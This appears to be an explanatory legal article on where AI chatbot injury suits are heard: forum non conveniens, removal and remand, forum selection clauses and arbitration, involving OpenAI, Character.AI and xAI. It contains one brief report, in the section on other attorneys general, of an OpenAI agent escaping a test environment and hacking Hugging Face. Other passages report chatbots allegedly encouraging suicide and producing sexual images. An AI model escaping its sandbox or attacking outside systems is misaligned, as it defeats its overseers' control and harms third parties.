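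Californian law is not better for every plaintiff. In California, someone whose only injury is the distress of seeing another person hurt can usually claim only if the victim was a close relative. Most of the thirty September plaintiffs were at the school, and they would probably argue that they were in danger themselves. Canadian courts mainly ask whether mental injury to someone in the plaintiff's position was reasonably foreseeable, which may be an easier test for a teacher or a classmate to meet. OpenAI also gains a defence in an American court that a judge in Vancouver would not apply, since it claims that the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects conversations with chatbots.

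The table shows the likely position under each combination of court and law. The middle column assumes British Columbian law governs every part of the claim.

| | British Columbia court, British Columbia law | California court, British Columbia law | California court, California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor's care and lost earnings | Full compensation | Full compensation | Full compensation |
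| Survivor's pain and suffering | Up to about C$475,000 | Probably the same limit | No general limit |
| Parents' loss of a child's companionship | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Recoverable, with no general limit |
| Claim by a dead child's estate | None, according to the families' lawyers | Probably none | Allowed, though what it can recover depends partly on whether the child survived the injury for a time |
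| Punitive damages | Possible but modest | Canadian principles, with the amount probably set by a Californian jury | Possible in survivors' and estates' claims, often limited to less than ten times the other damages |
| Gathering evidence | Canadian rules | American rules | American rules |

Canada's limit on damages for pain and suffering may not apply in California, because the Ontario Court of Appeal ruled in *Somers v. Fournier* (2002) that the limit is procedural, and courts generally use their own procedure. But Judge Corley would not have to classify it the same way, and *Hurtado* treated a limit on damages as part of the law to be chosen. California does not allow punitive damages in the relatives' own wrongful-death claim, so a bereaved family needs a valid claim by the estate to get them. If British Columbian law decided what an estate can claim, that family could lose its punitive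 damages even in San Francisco.

Bereaved parents therefore need to win on both forum and choice of law. If they win only on forum, they will have American lawyers, a jury and American discovery, but possibly not much more money than a Vancouver court would award.

### The chat logs

Access to evidence depends on the court, regardless of which country's law decides the damages. Sharma said in September that the province had asked OpenAI for the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT and that the company had refused. On 3 December Judge Corley ordered the conversations made public from 8 December, with some parts withheld, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI and Altman had asked her to keep the logs sealed.

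American courts traditionally keep their records open to the public, and a party that wants to seal them must give specific and compelling reasons. Judge Corley found that the company had not done so, and that sealing everything was particularly inappropriate when the media had already described many of the conversations. She allowed narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had requested, including of advice on making weapons and explosives. But she refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

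OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's investigation as reasons for secrecy. The judge noted that the RCMP had not asked her to seal anything, that the province opposed sealing, and that in more than a month nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. She may view the forum question differently, since it depends on other factors, but OpenAI is again relying on the interests of a province that disagrees with it about what those interests are.

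Canadian courts are also open, so a judge in Vancouver might eventually have released the same logs. But the families would probably have waited longer and learned less about OpenAI's internal decisions. In British Columbia, a party must generally keep documents obtained from its opponent confidential until someone uses them in open court. A company usually offers one representative for up to seven hours of questioning before trial. Under American federal rules, each side can normally question ten witnesses, including former employees, for up to seven hours each. The additional witnesses are important because the dispute concerns who at OpenAI overruled whom.

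A separate American statute lets people involved in foreign lawsuits ask a federal judge to order someone in the United States to hand over documents or testify. If Judge Corley rules that the families must sue in Canada, they could use it to seek evidence from OpenAI's reviewers in San Francisco. The judge who received the request could refuse or narrow it.

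## Florida's lawsuit and the chatbot injury claims: state court or federal court

OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge cases heard in another country. In most other injury suits against chatbot companies, the parties instead dispute whether a state or federal judge should hear the case. Lawyers will spend months arguing over this even though the two courts may be a few streets apart and apply the same state's law.

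State courts can hear almost any claim, but federal courts can hear only certain kinds of case. The two kinds that matter here are federal-question cases, which arise under federal law, and diversity cases, which are disputes over more than $75,000 between citizens of different states or between an American and a foreigner. A defendant can generally remove a case from state to federal court only if the plaintiff could have filed it in federal court.

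### Florida v. OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman in Highlands County, a largely rural part of central Florida. It was the first suit by a state against OpenAI, according to Rinkerman (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) had ten counts, all under Florida law, and demanded a jury trial. The state also asked for a ruling that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers the health or safety of a whole community.

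OpenAI removed the case to the federal court in Fort Pierce on 2 July. It based its argument on one count, in which Florida accused it of an unfair trade practice for collecting data from children under 13 without the parental notice and consent that the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires. Florida had stated in its complaint that it was making no federal claim. OpenAI replied that the count arose under federal law anyway, and that applying COPPA to AI services was a novel question, as Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reported.

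Florida called the removal "preposterous" and an attempt at delay, and asked Judge Aileen Cannon to send the case back and order OpenAI to pay the state's costs (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). She remanded the case in September. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), she had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims that rest on a breach of federal law, and COPPA did not completely pre-empt them.

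### Why the case was not a federal one

A case normally raises a federal question only if the plaintiff's own claim depends on federal law. A federal defence, however strong, is not enough. OpenAI could not have removed Florida's suit to federal court by arguing that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes, although that may be its most important defence.

Two exceptions let a defendant argue that a claim is federal even if the complaint presents it as a state-law claim. First, a state-law claim can count as federal if it contains a federal issue that the judge must decide, that the parties dispute, that matters to the federal system as a whole, and that a federal court can hear without upsetting the division of work between federal and state courts. The second exception is complete pre-emption, where Congress has displaced state law so thoroughly that any claim in the area is federal.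 The U.S. Supreme Court has found this in only a handful of statutes, such as the one on employee benefit plans.

The closest precedent is probably *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986). Families from Canada and Scotland sued an Ohio drug company in an Ohio state court over birth defects that they blamed on a morning-sickness drug. One of their claims relied on a breach of federal labelling law. The company removed the case to federal court and persuaded the judge to dismiss it on forum non conveniens grounds. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the case should have stayed in state court. Because Congress had not let private people sue under the labelling law, a state claim that relied on a breach of that law did not become a federal case.

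OpenAI's argument was not quite "preposterous", because COPPA lets states sue in federal court. But Florida chose not to use that power, and plaintiffs generally decide which law they sue under.

Diversity jurisdiction was not available either. A state is not a citizen of any state, so a suit in which a state is the real plaintiff cannot be between citizens of different states, even when the defendant is from California. Companies have tried to avoid this rule by arguing that the state is only representing its residents. In *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to count the state's residents as plaintiffs under a federal statute on mass actions, because Mississippi was the only plaintiff.

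Federal law generally bars appeals against a remand of this kind, so OpenAI gained about ten weeks. On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Uthmeier wants to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists the injunction request as undecided.

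A successful removal could have gained OpenAI much more than ten weeks, because the federal panel can send a case in federal court to another state as part of an MDL. In 2023 Florida sued Meta over children's use of social media in a federal court in Florida, with a claim under COPPA, and the case went into an MDL before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Northern California. When Florida asked to return the case to the state for trial, she refused, ruling that COPPA suits must generally be filed where the defendant is located, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*. She rejected Florida's argument based on a Meta subsidiary incorporated in the state. That experience probably explains why Florida was careful to make no federal claim against OpenAI.

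### The other attorneys general

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each under its own consumer protection law and in its own courts. They share lawyers and long identical passages in their complaints, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found. They filed in these counties:

| State | County |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Maricopa |
| Arkansas | Faulkner |
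| Idaho | Ada |
| Iowa | Polk |
| Kansas | Shawnee |
| Montana | Lewis and Clark |
| Nebraska | Buffalo |
| West Virginia | Mason |

Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas and Montana sued in the counties that contain their state capitals. Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in smaller counties elsewhere, as Florida had. They may have wanted jurors from places with no technology industry, or a lawyer may simply have had an office there.

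As of 5 December 2026, the press had reported no attempt by OpenAI to remove any of the eight cases to federal court. A defendant normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to do so, so the deadline has probably passed unless the states were slow to serve theirs. Arkansas and Montana also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data unlawfully, which might have given it an argument for removal like the one it tried in Florida. Judge Cannon's ruling doesn't bind federal judges in those states, but it would have counted against that argument.

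Texas sued in its own state court later in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November over an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). At least eleven states are therefore suing OpenAI in their own courts, and no panel can bring those cases before one judge.

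This could leave OpenAI under several inconsistent orders. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, the eight states want penalties, damages, changes to how ChatGPT works, and limits on developing models that can improve themselves. A county judge in Nebraska could therefore be asked to restrict research in San Francisco.

Suing at home also carries a risk for the states, because each state's highest court makes the final decision on what counts as a public nuisance there. Opsahl (2026) reported in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, compared the suits with the opioid litigation. In that litigation, Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson in state court, but the state's highest court threw out the award in 2021 because it concluded that public nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

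### The pastor and the widow

Private claimants can't rely on the rule that protects states. If a Floridian sued OpenAI in a Florida state court, the company could normally remove the case to federal court because the two are citizens of different states. OpenAI is a citizen of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and of California, where it has its head office.

If the plaintiff sued in California, a San Francisco company could not use diversity jurisdiction to remove the case to federal court, because the forum-defendant rule bars defendants from doing so in their home state's courts. Diversity jurisdiction exists to protect outsiders from local prejudice, and a company has little need for that protection at home. Some companies try to avoid the rule by removing a case before they are formally served. Several federal appeals courts have allowed this, so careful plaintiffs serve their papers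 quickly.

A Floridian who wants to keep a case in state court has a better chance in California than in Florida. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reported that a Florida pastor sued in California state court. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

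California law may have attracted him too. Since 2023, Florida has generally barred people from recovering any damages for negligence if they were more than half to blame for their own injury. In California, a jury reduces the damages in proportion to the person's share of the blame. The difference matters a great deal to someone who put off seeing a doctor, although a California judge might apply Florida's rule.

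The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If she had sued only OpenAI in a Florida state court, the company could probably have moved the case to federal court. Suing in Florida gave her a court near the witnesses and the police records.

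The forum-defendant rule also helps foreign plaintiffs. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California state court over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued in San Francisco Superior Court in October 2026. But the rule only prevents removal to federal court, and Californian judges can still decline a case in favour of a foreign court. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), the state's highest court made Norwegian and Swedish families pursue their claims over Californian heart valves in Scandinavian courts.

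A 2005 statute lets a defendant remove most large class actions to federal court, even from its home state's courts, unless most of the class lives in that state. In October, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over children's data directly in the federal court in San Francisco. Injury claims rarely suit a class action, because each person's medical history is different.

### Garcia, Raine and the coordinated cases

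The first prominent lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot was filed in federal court. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in Orlando in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for role-play with chatbots. That October, she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in federal court in Orlando.

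In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. Both rulings were important for later plaintiffs, although other trial judges don't have to follow them. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning.

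Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, and his parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, that August. Edelson (2026), the firm that represents them and the Tumbler Ridge families, calls it the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's dependence on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions. The press had reported no verdict by 5 December 2026.

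More families sued in November 2025. They filed four cases in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*. Los Angeles was an understandable choice because a judge there was preparing the first social media addiction cases for trial. But California can bring similar state cases from different counties before one judge, much as the federal panel does with an MDL. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 13 cases in San Francisco on 30 January 2026, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer. Other accounts give the number as 12.

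The cases came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). Four more suits, including the Habib family's, followed in October, and the lawyers expect them to join the other cases. On 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

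OpenAI has not always preferred federal court. In March 2026 it asked a federal judge in San Francisco to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder-suicide, arguing that the coordinated state proceeding covered the same issues, according to *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (Mealey's, 2026). Defending such claims in one court is cheaper than defending them in two.

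Plaintiffs' lawyers do not always prefer state court. Edelson's firm filed *Raine* in state court but filed the Tumbler Ridge cases in the federal court in the same city. It also sued in federal court for the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide after conversations with Google's Gemini. The firm may have chosen federal court for the Tumbler Ridge cases partly to keep control of them, since in state court they would probably have joined a proceeding that several other firms were already running. That motive cannot explain the Gavalas case, because the state proceeding covers only suits against OpenAI.

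### Two tracks against social media companies

The litigation over social media addiction is the best guide to how the choice between state and federal court might affect chatbot cases. Thousands of children, parents, school districts and states have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, alleging that they designed their apps to keep children hooked. Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the coordinated state cases in Los Angeles, and Judge Rogers oversees the federal MDL.

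The two judges disagreed early on. In October 2023 Judge Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims because she did not think a social media platform was a product, but she let a broad negligence claim proceed. A month later Judge Rogers went through the apps feature by feature and allowed some product liability claims. She held that Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, barred claims over several features, including the endless feed. Judge Kuhl thought Section 230 did not bar the negligence claim, because the features allegedly harmed children regardless of the content they saw.

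The state track reached a jury first. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it punitive damages, to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Two of the twelve jurors consistently sided with the companies, but they could not block the verdict because California requires only nine votes. A federal jury must normally be unanimous. Meta then opposed combining the second and third Los Angeles trials, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

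New Mexico also did well by keeping its case against Meta in state court. It won a $375 million penalty from a jury in March 2026, followed in August by an order for another $567 million to repair the harm. A large group of states had sued Meta in federal court in October 2023, about six weeks before New Mexico did, but they were still waiting for a trial when New Mexico got its verdict.

The federal track was slower, but the plaintiffs still made progress there. Judge Rogers mostly refused to end the states' case without a trial and scheduled one for August 2026 with an advisory jury, whose verdict would not bind her (Law360, *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*). That month, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

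New Mexico's awards come to roughly $440 per resident. The settlement would be about $53 per person if it covered the whole country, or about $160 if it covered a third of it. But Meta can appeal a judgment, so settlement money is much more certain. The New Mexico verdict may also have made Meta more willing to settle with the other states, so the two tracks can't be compared cleanly.

### What each side hopes to gain

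The table compares the two systems for an injury suit in San Francisco.

| | California state court | Federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Jury | Twelve people from one county, of whom nine must agree | Six to twelve people from several counties, who must normally all agree |
| Surviving a motion to dismiss | The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they amount to a legal claim | The alleged facts must also make the claim plausible |
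| Expert witnesses | The judge excludes speculation and opinions without a sound basis | The side calling the expert must show that the opinion is more likely than not reliable |
| Precedent on federal law | California's appeal courts and the U.S. Supreme Court | The Ninth Circuit and the U.S. Supreme Court |

The jury rule probably matters most, because a plaintiff in state court can win without persuading three of the jurors. That rule doesn't apply in Florida's courts, where civil juries have six members who must all agree, so it gives Florida no reason to prefer them. Florida's advantages in its own courts are that the jurors come from Highlands County and that no panel can send the case to California.

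Pleading standards matter because families often sue before they have seen the company's records. A federal judge can dismiss a claim that OpenAI ignored internal warnings if the complaint gives too few facts to make it plausible. California state judges are usually more lenient when the defendant holds the information. Chat logs reduce this difference between the courts, since relatives who can open the dead person's account already have the most important evidence.

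Expert evidence may be a greater obstacle for families. They must show that the chatbot helped cause a suicide, often in someone who was already ill, and there is little research on that question. Companies tend to think federal judges are stricter about expert testimony, but state courts have moved closer to the federal approach. California's highest court told trial judges in 2012 to keep out speculative expert opinion, and Florida's state courts adopted the federal test in 2019.

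OpenAI has won at least one lawsuit over ChatGPT's output in state court. In 2023 a Georgia radio host sued it for defamation in a state court after ChatGPT invented a legal complaint against him. OpenAI removed the case to federal court, where a judge sent it back without making the company pay the host's legal fees, according to Law360's *OpenAI Ducks Fees As Ga. Defamation Suit Is Remanded*. The state judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial.

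Section 230 gives chatbot companies less reason than it gave Meta to care whether a case is heard in state or federal court. It protects online services from liability for information "provided by another information content provider", usually a user. ChatGPT composes its own answers, so it is hard to say that someone else provided them. Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defences in *Raine*. That defence would be stronger where a chatbot repeats a web page almost word for word.

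The U.S. Supreme Court has never settled how far Section 230 reaches, so state and federal judges in the same city can interpret it differently. Federal precedent does not always favour companies. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after three young men died in a car travelling at more than 110 miles an hour. The parents' claim concerned Snap's own design rather than anything another user had posted. Families suing OpenAI make a similar claim about the design of a chatbot that, they say, agrees with whatever a suicidal teenager tells it.

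## Grok users and the contract that names Texas

Florida and OpenAI argued over the court only after the lawsuit had begun, but a company can try to settle the matter in advance by putting a forum selection clause in its user terms. Two of Elon Musk's companies, the social network X (formerly Twitter) and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, use such clauses to send disputes to Texas.

### Why Fort Worth

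X's terms used to name California courts for disputes. In September 2024 the company moved its head office from San Francisco to Bastrop, a town near Austin, and from 15 November its terms instead named the federal court for the Northern District of Texas and the state courts of Tarrant County. The law professor John Coyle, in Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024), found the choice of Texas unsurprising but the choice of courts very odd. The Tarrant County courts sit in Fort Worth, more than 200 miles from Bastrop, whereas Dell, Apple and Microsoft all name courts near their head offices.

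X did not answer reporters' questions about its reasons. The ABA Journal noted that the federal court covering Bastrop has far fewer Republican-appointed judges than the one covering Fort Worth. Fort Worth also has only a few federal judges, so a company can guess who will hear its case. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that one of them, Reed O'Connor, has handled two suits involving Musk's companies and listed Tesla stock in his 2023 financial disclosure. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told KQED that X was doing "a form of judge shopping".

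Coyle thinks a judge should refuse to enforce a clause that a company admits it wrote to get sympathetic judges, but he doesn't expect any company to admit that. If X gave a plausible reason, such as having lawyers in Dallas, he would enforce the clause, because he thinks it would be corrosive for American judges to start treating one another as biased.

X's terms cover people who use Grok on X, while xAI has separate terms for its own website and app. In early 2025, xAI's terms sent disputes to private arbitration. Later that year they named Tarrant County instead, and xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force from 10 April, added the state courts of Wichita County. The 2026 terms are governed by Texas law, bar class actions and apply to "pending and future disputes", but xAI can still sue users in their own countries.

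### Whether the user agreed

A judge asked to enforce such a clause first decides whether the user agreed to it, then whether to enforce it. Austin Skaggs, a Californian, won on whether he had agreed. In May 2026 he filed a proposed class action in Northern California, alleging that xAI had disclosed Grok users' private queries to third parties. xAI asked Judge Beth Labson Freeman to transfer the case to Texas. Both sides accepted that it should go there if Skaggs had a contract with xAI, according to *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* on Goldman's Technology & Marketing Law Blog.

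Skaggs had not ticked a box accepting the terms. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading of California law, a website can still bind a user in that position if it gives "reasonably conspicuous notice" of the terms and the user then does something that clearly shows agreement. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Judge Freeman went through the two screens xAI relied on.

The sign-up screen had a black background and four buttons, for signing up with X, email, Apple or Google. Below them was a line for people who already had an account, then empty space, and at the bottom a light grey sentence saying that anyone who continued agreed to the terms. The links in that sentence were underlined, but they were white, which was hard to tell from the light grey text, and the headings were white too. Judge Freeman reasoned that a new user would pick one button and have no reason to read on, particularly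 past a line meant for existing users.

Under a notice on the chat screen, anyone who messaged Grok agreed to the terms. xAI told the court that the notice was directly beneath the box where users type. The judge replied, "Nothing is directly beneath the query box except a lot of empty space." The links on the screen were not underlined.

She accepted that someone who opened an optional account and discussed his health and finances with Grok should expect some terms to apply. But that could not make up for a notice he would probably miss, and on 13 August 2026 she refused to transfer the case.

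Devin Rose relied on the same sign-up screen in a suit over automatic renewals of his Grok subscription. He had joined in March 2025, when xAI's terms still required arbitration. On 22 October, Judge Noël Wise adopted Judge Freeman's reasoning and refused to send the case to arbitration, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026).

X has had more success in court with its own sign-up page. In *Taddeo-Waite v. X Corp* (2025), the judge thought that blue links placed among the buttons gave sufficient notice. In *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2025), Goldman doubted that the notice met recent Ninth Circuit standards and pointed out that the plaintiff had no lawyer. Small differences in layout can therefore decide which state hears a case.

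The company controls the layout of its sign-up screens. A compulsory tick-box would have avoided most of the argument in *Skaggs*, though some businesses fear that an extra step loses them customers. Because the company can change the screens, Judge Freeman's ruling protects people who signed up on the old ones much better than it protects future users.

### Whether the judge enforces the clause

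Once there is an agreement, the company usually wins the dispute over where the case is heard. In *Atlantic Marine Construction Co. v. U.S. District Court* (2013), a Virginia builder hired a Texas subcontractor to work at a Texas army base. Their contract named courts in Virginia, but the subcontractor sued in Texas. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the clause did not make Texas an improper venue, since statutes rather than contracts define venue. The builder could still ask for a transfer to Virginia, and the judge should grant it in all but the most exceptional cases.

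The decision changes the usual balancing test for transfers in three ways:

- The plaintiff's choice of court counts for nothing.
- The judge ignores the parties' own convenience, because they settled that in the contract, and considers only public interests such as crowded courts.
- The new court applies its own state's choice-of-law rules. After an ordinary transfer at a defendant's request, it would use those of the state where the plaintiff first sued.

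Because of the last change, Skaggs could have lost his claim under a Californian privacy statute that allows $5,000 for each violation without proof of loss. In Fort Worth, xAI could have argued under Texas choice-of-law rules that the contract's choice of Texas law defeated that claim. His claim under federal wiretap law would have survived.

A plaintiff can resist by showing that the clause itself is unreasonable. The District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia traces that test to *Bremen*, a 1972 U.S. Supreme Court case about an oil rig damaged on its way to Italy. The exception is narrow even for consumers. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court held a Washington State couple to a clause on their cruise tickets that named Florida, partly because such clauses save companies money that they might pass on in lower fares.

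A California judge sent a suit against X over AI agents to Texas because the plaintiff, the software company Eliza Labs, had not shown the "grave inconvenience" needed to avoid the transfer (MLex, 2025). Forum clauses can also send Americans to foreign courts. Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Sheds Suit Over Direct Message Feature on Forum Grounds* (2025) describes how an Illinois judge told subscribers to sue in England.

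### Ashley St. Clair

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in a New York state court in January 2026. She alleged that X users had prompted Grok to turn her photographs, including some from her childhood, into sexual images. xAI removed the case to federal court and sued her in the Northern District of Texas, arguing that she had broken the terms of service by suing in New York. The Texas suit went to Judge O'Connor.

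The New York judge refused to order emergency relief and asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). St. Clair called the Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360, *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*), but she conceded that she had seen the terms, the point on which Skaggs won. The judge enforced the clause on 23 June, and in July the court refused to delay the transfer while St. Clair asked the Second Circuit to intervene (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026).

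She therefore lost her choice of court before any judge had decided whether xAI was liable for the images. In August xAI was still asking the Texas court to let its own suit continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Damages for suing in the wrong court would probably be limited to legal costs, but even those could discourage someone with less money.

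St. Clair's claim did not depend on her having an X account. A woman who had never used X could have suffered the same injury if a stranger had uploaded her photograph, but xAI would have had no contract to enforce against her. She could have kept her case in New York if the court had jurisdiction over the company.

### People who never accepted the terms

A class action in San José over Grok's sexual images includes both kinds of victim, and three of the plaintiffs use X. According to KQED, xAI said that each had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of updated terms and kept using the site. Their lawyers replied that one had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later versions.

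The fourth plaintiff, who sues as South Carolina Roe, is not alleged to use X. She says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that Judge P. Casey Pitts declined on 28 September to pause the case or transfer it to Texas. Her presence made a transfer harder to justify, because enforcing the clause against the other three would have meant either splitting the case or sending her to a court she had never agreed to.

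State governments are not bound by the contract either when they enforce their own laws. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, over Grok's images (Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). In Britain, the MP Jess Asato is relying on data protection law, which gives her rights whether or not she has a contract with xAI. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that she wants the company to delete the images of her and stop Grok from making more.

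Minors have a weaker argument for avoiding the forum clause. California lets people under 18 cancel most contracts, and the plaintiffs in a class action over children's use of ChatGPT argue that OpenAI's terms are void for minors. Judges have been less willing to release minors who keep using the service. In 2012 a federal judge in Illinois held teenagers to Facebook's forum clause because they had kept using the site.

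Whether a contract clause binds a dead user's family depends on the state. California courts generally treat a wrongful death claim as the relatives' own, so a clause the user accepted does not bind them, although it can bind the estate. In Texas, the relatives' claim derives from the dead person's, so the state's Supreme Court held in *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009) that an arbitration clause does bind them. A company that makes users accept Texas law may therefore also gain an advantage if a user's parents sue over the user's death.

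### Arbitration and its cost

OpenAI's terms for American consumers require individual arbitration rather than a lawsuit in a distant court, though a new user can opt out within 30 days. They also waive class actions. Character.AI's terms require arbitration too. In September 2025, a Texas mother told the U.S. Senate that the company had used those terms against her family, based on an account her son opened at 15, and that they limited its liability to $100.

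xAI now combines the two methods. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which uses the company's latest name, took its present form on 27 October, five days after the *Rose* ruling. It names the Texas courts and sends a dispute to arbitration if that clause is unenforceable "for any reason". This would not have helped against Skaggs or Rose, because a user who never agreed to the terms has not agreed to the fallback either. It could help if a judge found an agreement but thought the choice of Texas unfair.

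Arbitration also protects a ban on class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law displaces state rules against class waivers in consumer arbitration clauses. A waiver that applies in court lacks this protection. But since 2022 a federal statute has let people with sexual harassment claims reject arbitration clauses they accepted before the dispute, and some victims of Grok's images may be able to use it. The statute does not affect clauses that name a court.

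Claimants' lawyers have responded with mass arbitration. The company normally pays most of the arbitrators' fees, so thousands of separate claims can cost it millions of dollars before anyone considers their merits. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, as its own contract required, at $1,900 each in fees, or about $9.5 million in total.

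Amazon dropped its consumer arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 arbitration demands over its Alexa devices. It brought the clause back on 14 August 2026, with rules for handling mass claims in batches. OpenAI's terms also group similar claims into batches. Such rules reduce arbitration fees, but judges can reject them, as the Ninth Circuit did with the ticket seller Live Nation's version in 2024.

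### Marshall, Texas, and courts that want cases

A contract's forum clause decides which court hears a case, but courts can also try to attract cases. The best-known American example is the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, which hears many of its patent cases in Marshall, a town of about 23,000 people. In 2015, when a patent owner could sue a company almost anywhere it sold its products, about 44 per cent of the country's new patent suits went to the Eastern District. One of its judges, Rodney Gilstrap, received more than a quarter of the national total.

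"Forum Selling", a 2016 article by the law professors Daniel Klerman and Greg Reilly, gave this practice its name. Because plaintiffs choose the court, a judge who wants more cases has a reason to favour them. The judge may want interesting work, prestige, or business for local lawyers and hotels. Klerman and Reilly pointed to procedure more than to rulings on patent law. The judges made it harder to win without a trial, were reluctant to transfer or pause cases, and assigned cases so predictably that plaintiffs could often choose their judge. Defendants then paid to settle weak claims.

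Defenders of the court answered that patent owners came for experienced judges and early trial dates. They could also cite a 2010 study by Mark Lemley, which found that patent owners won a larger share of their cases in several other districts. The study is weaker evidence than it looks, because a court that pushes defendants to settle decides fewer cases, and those cases may not be typical.

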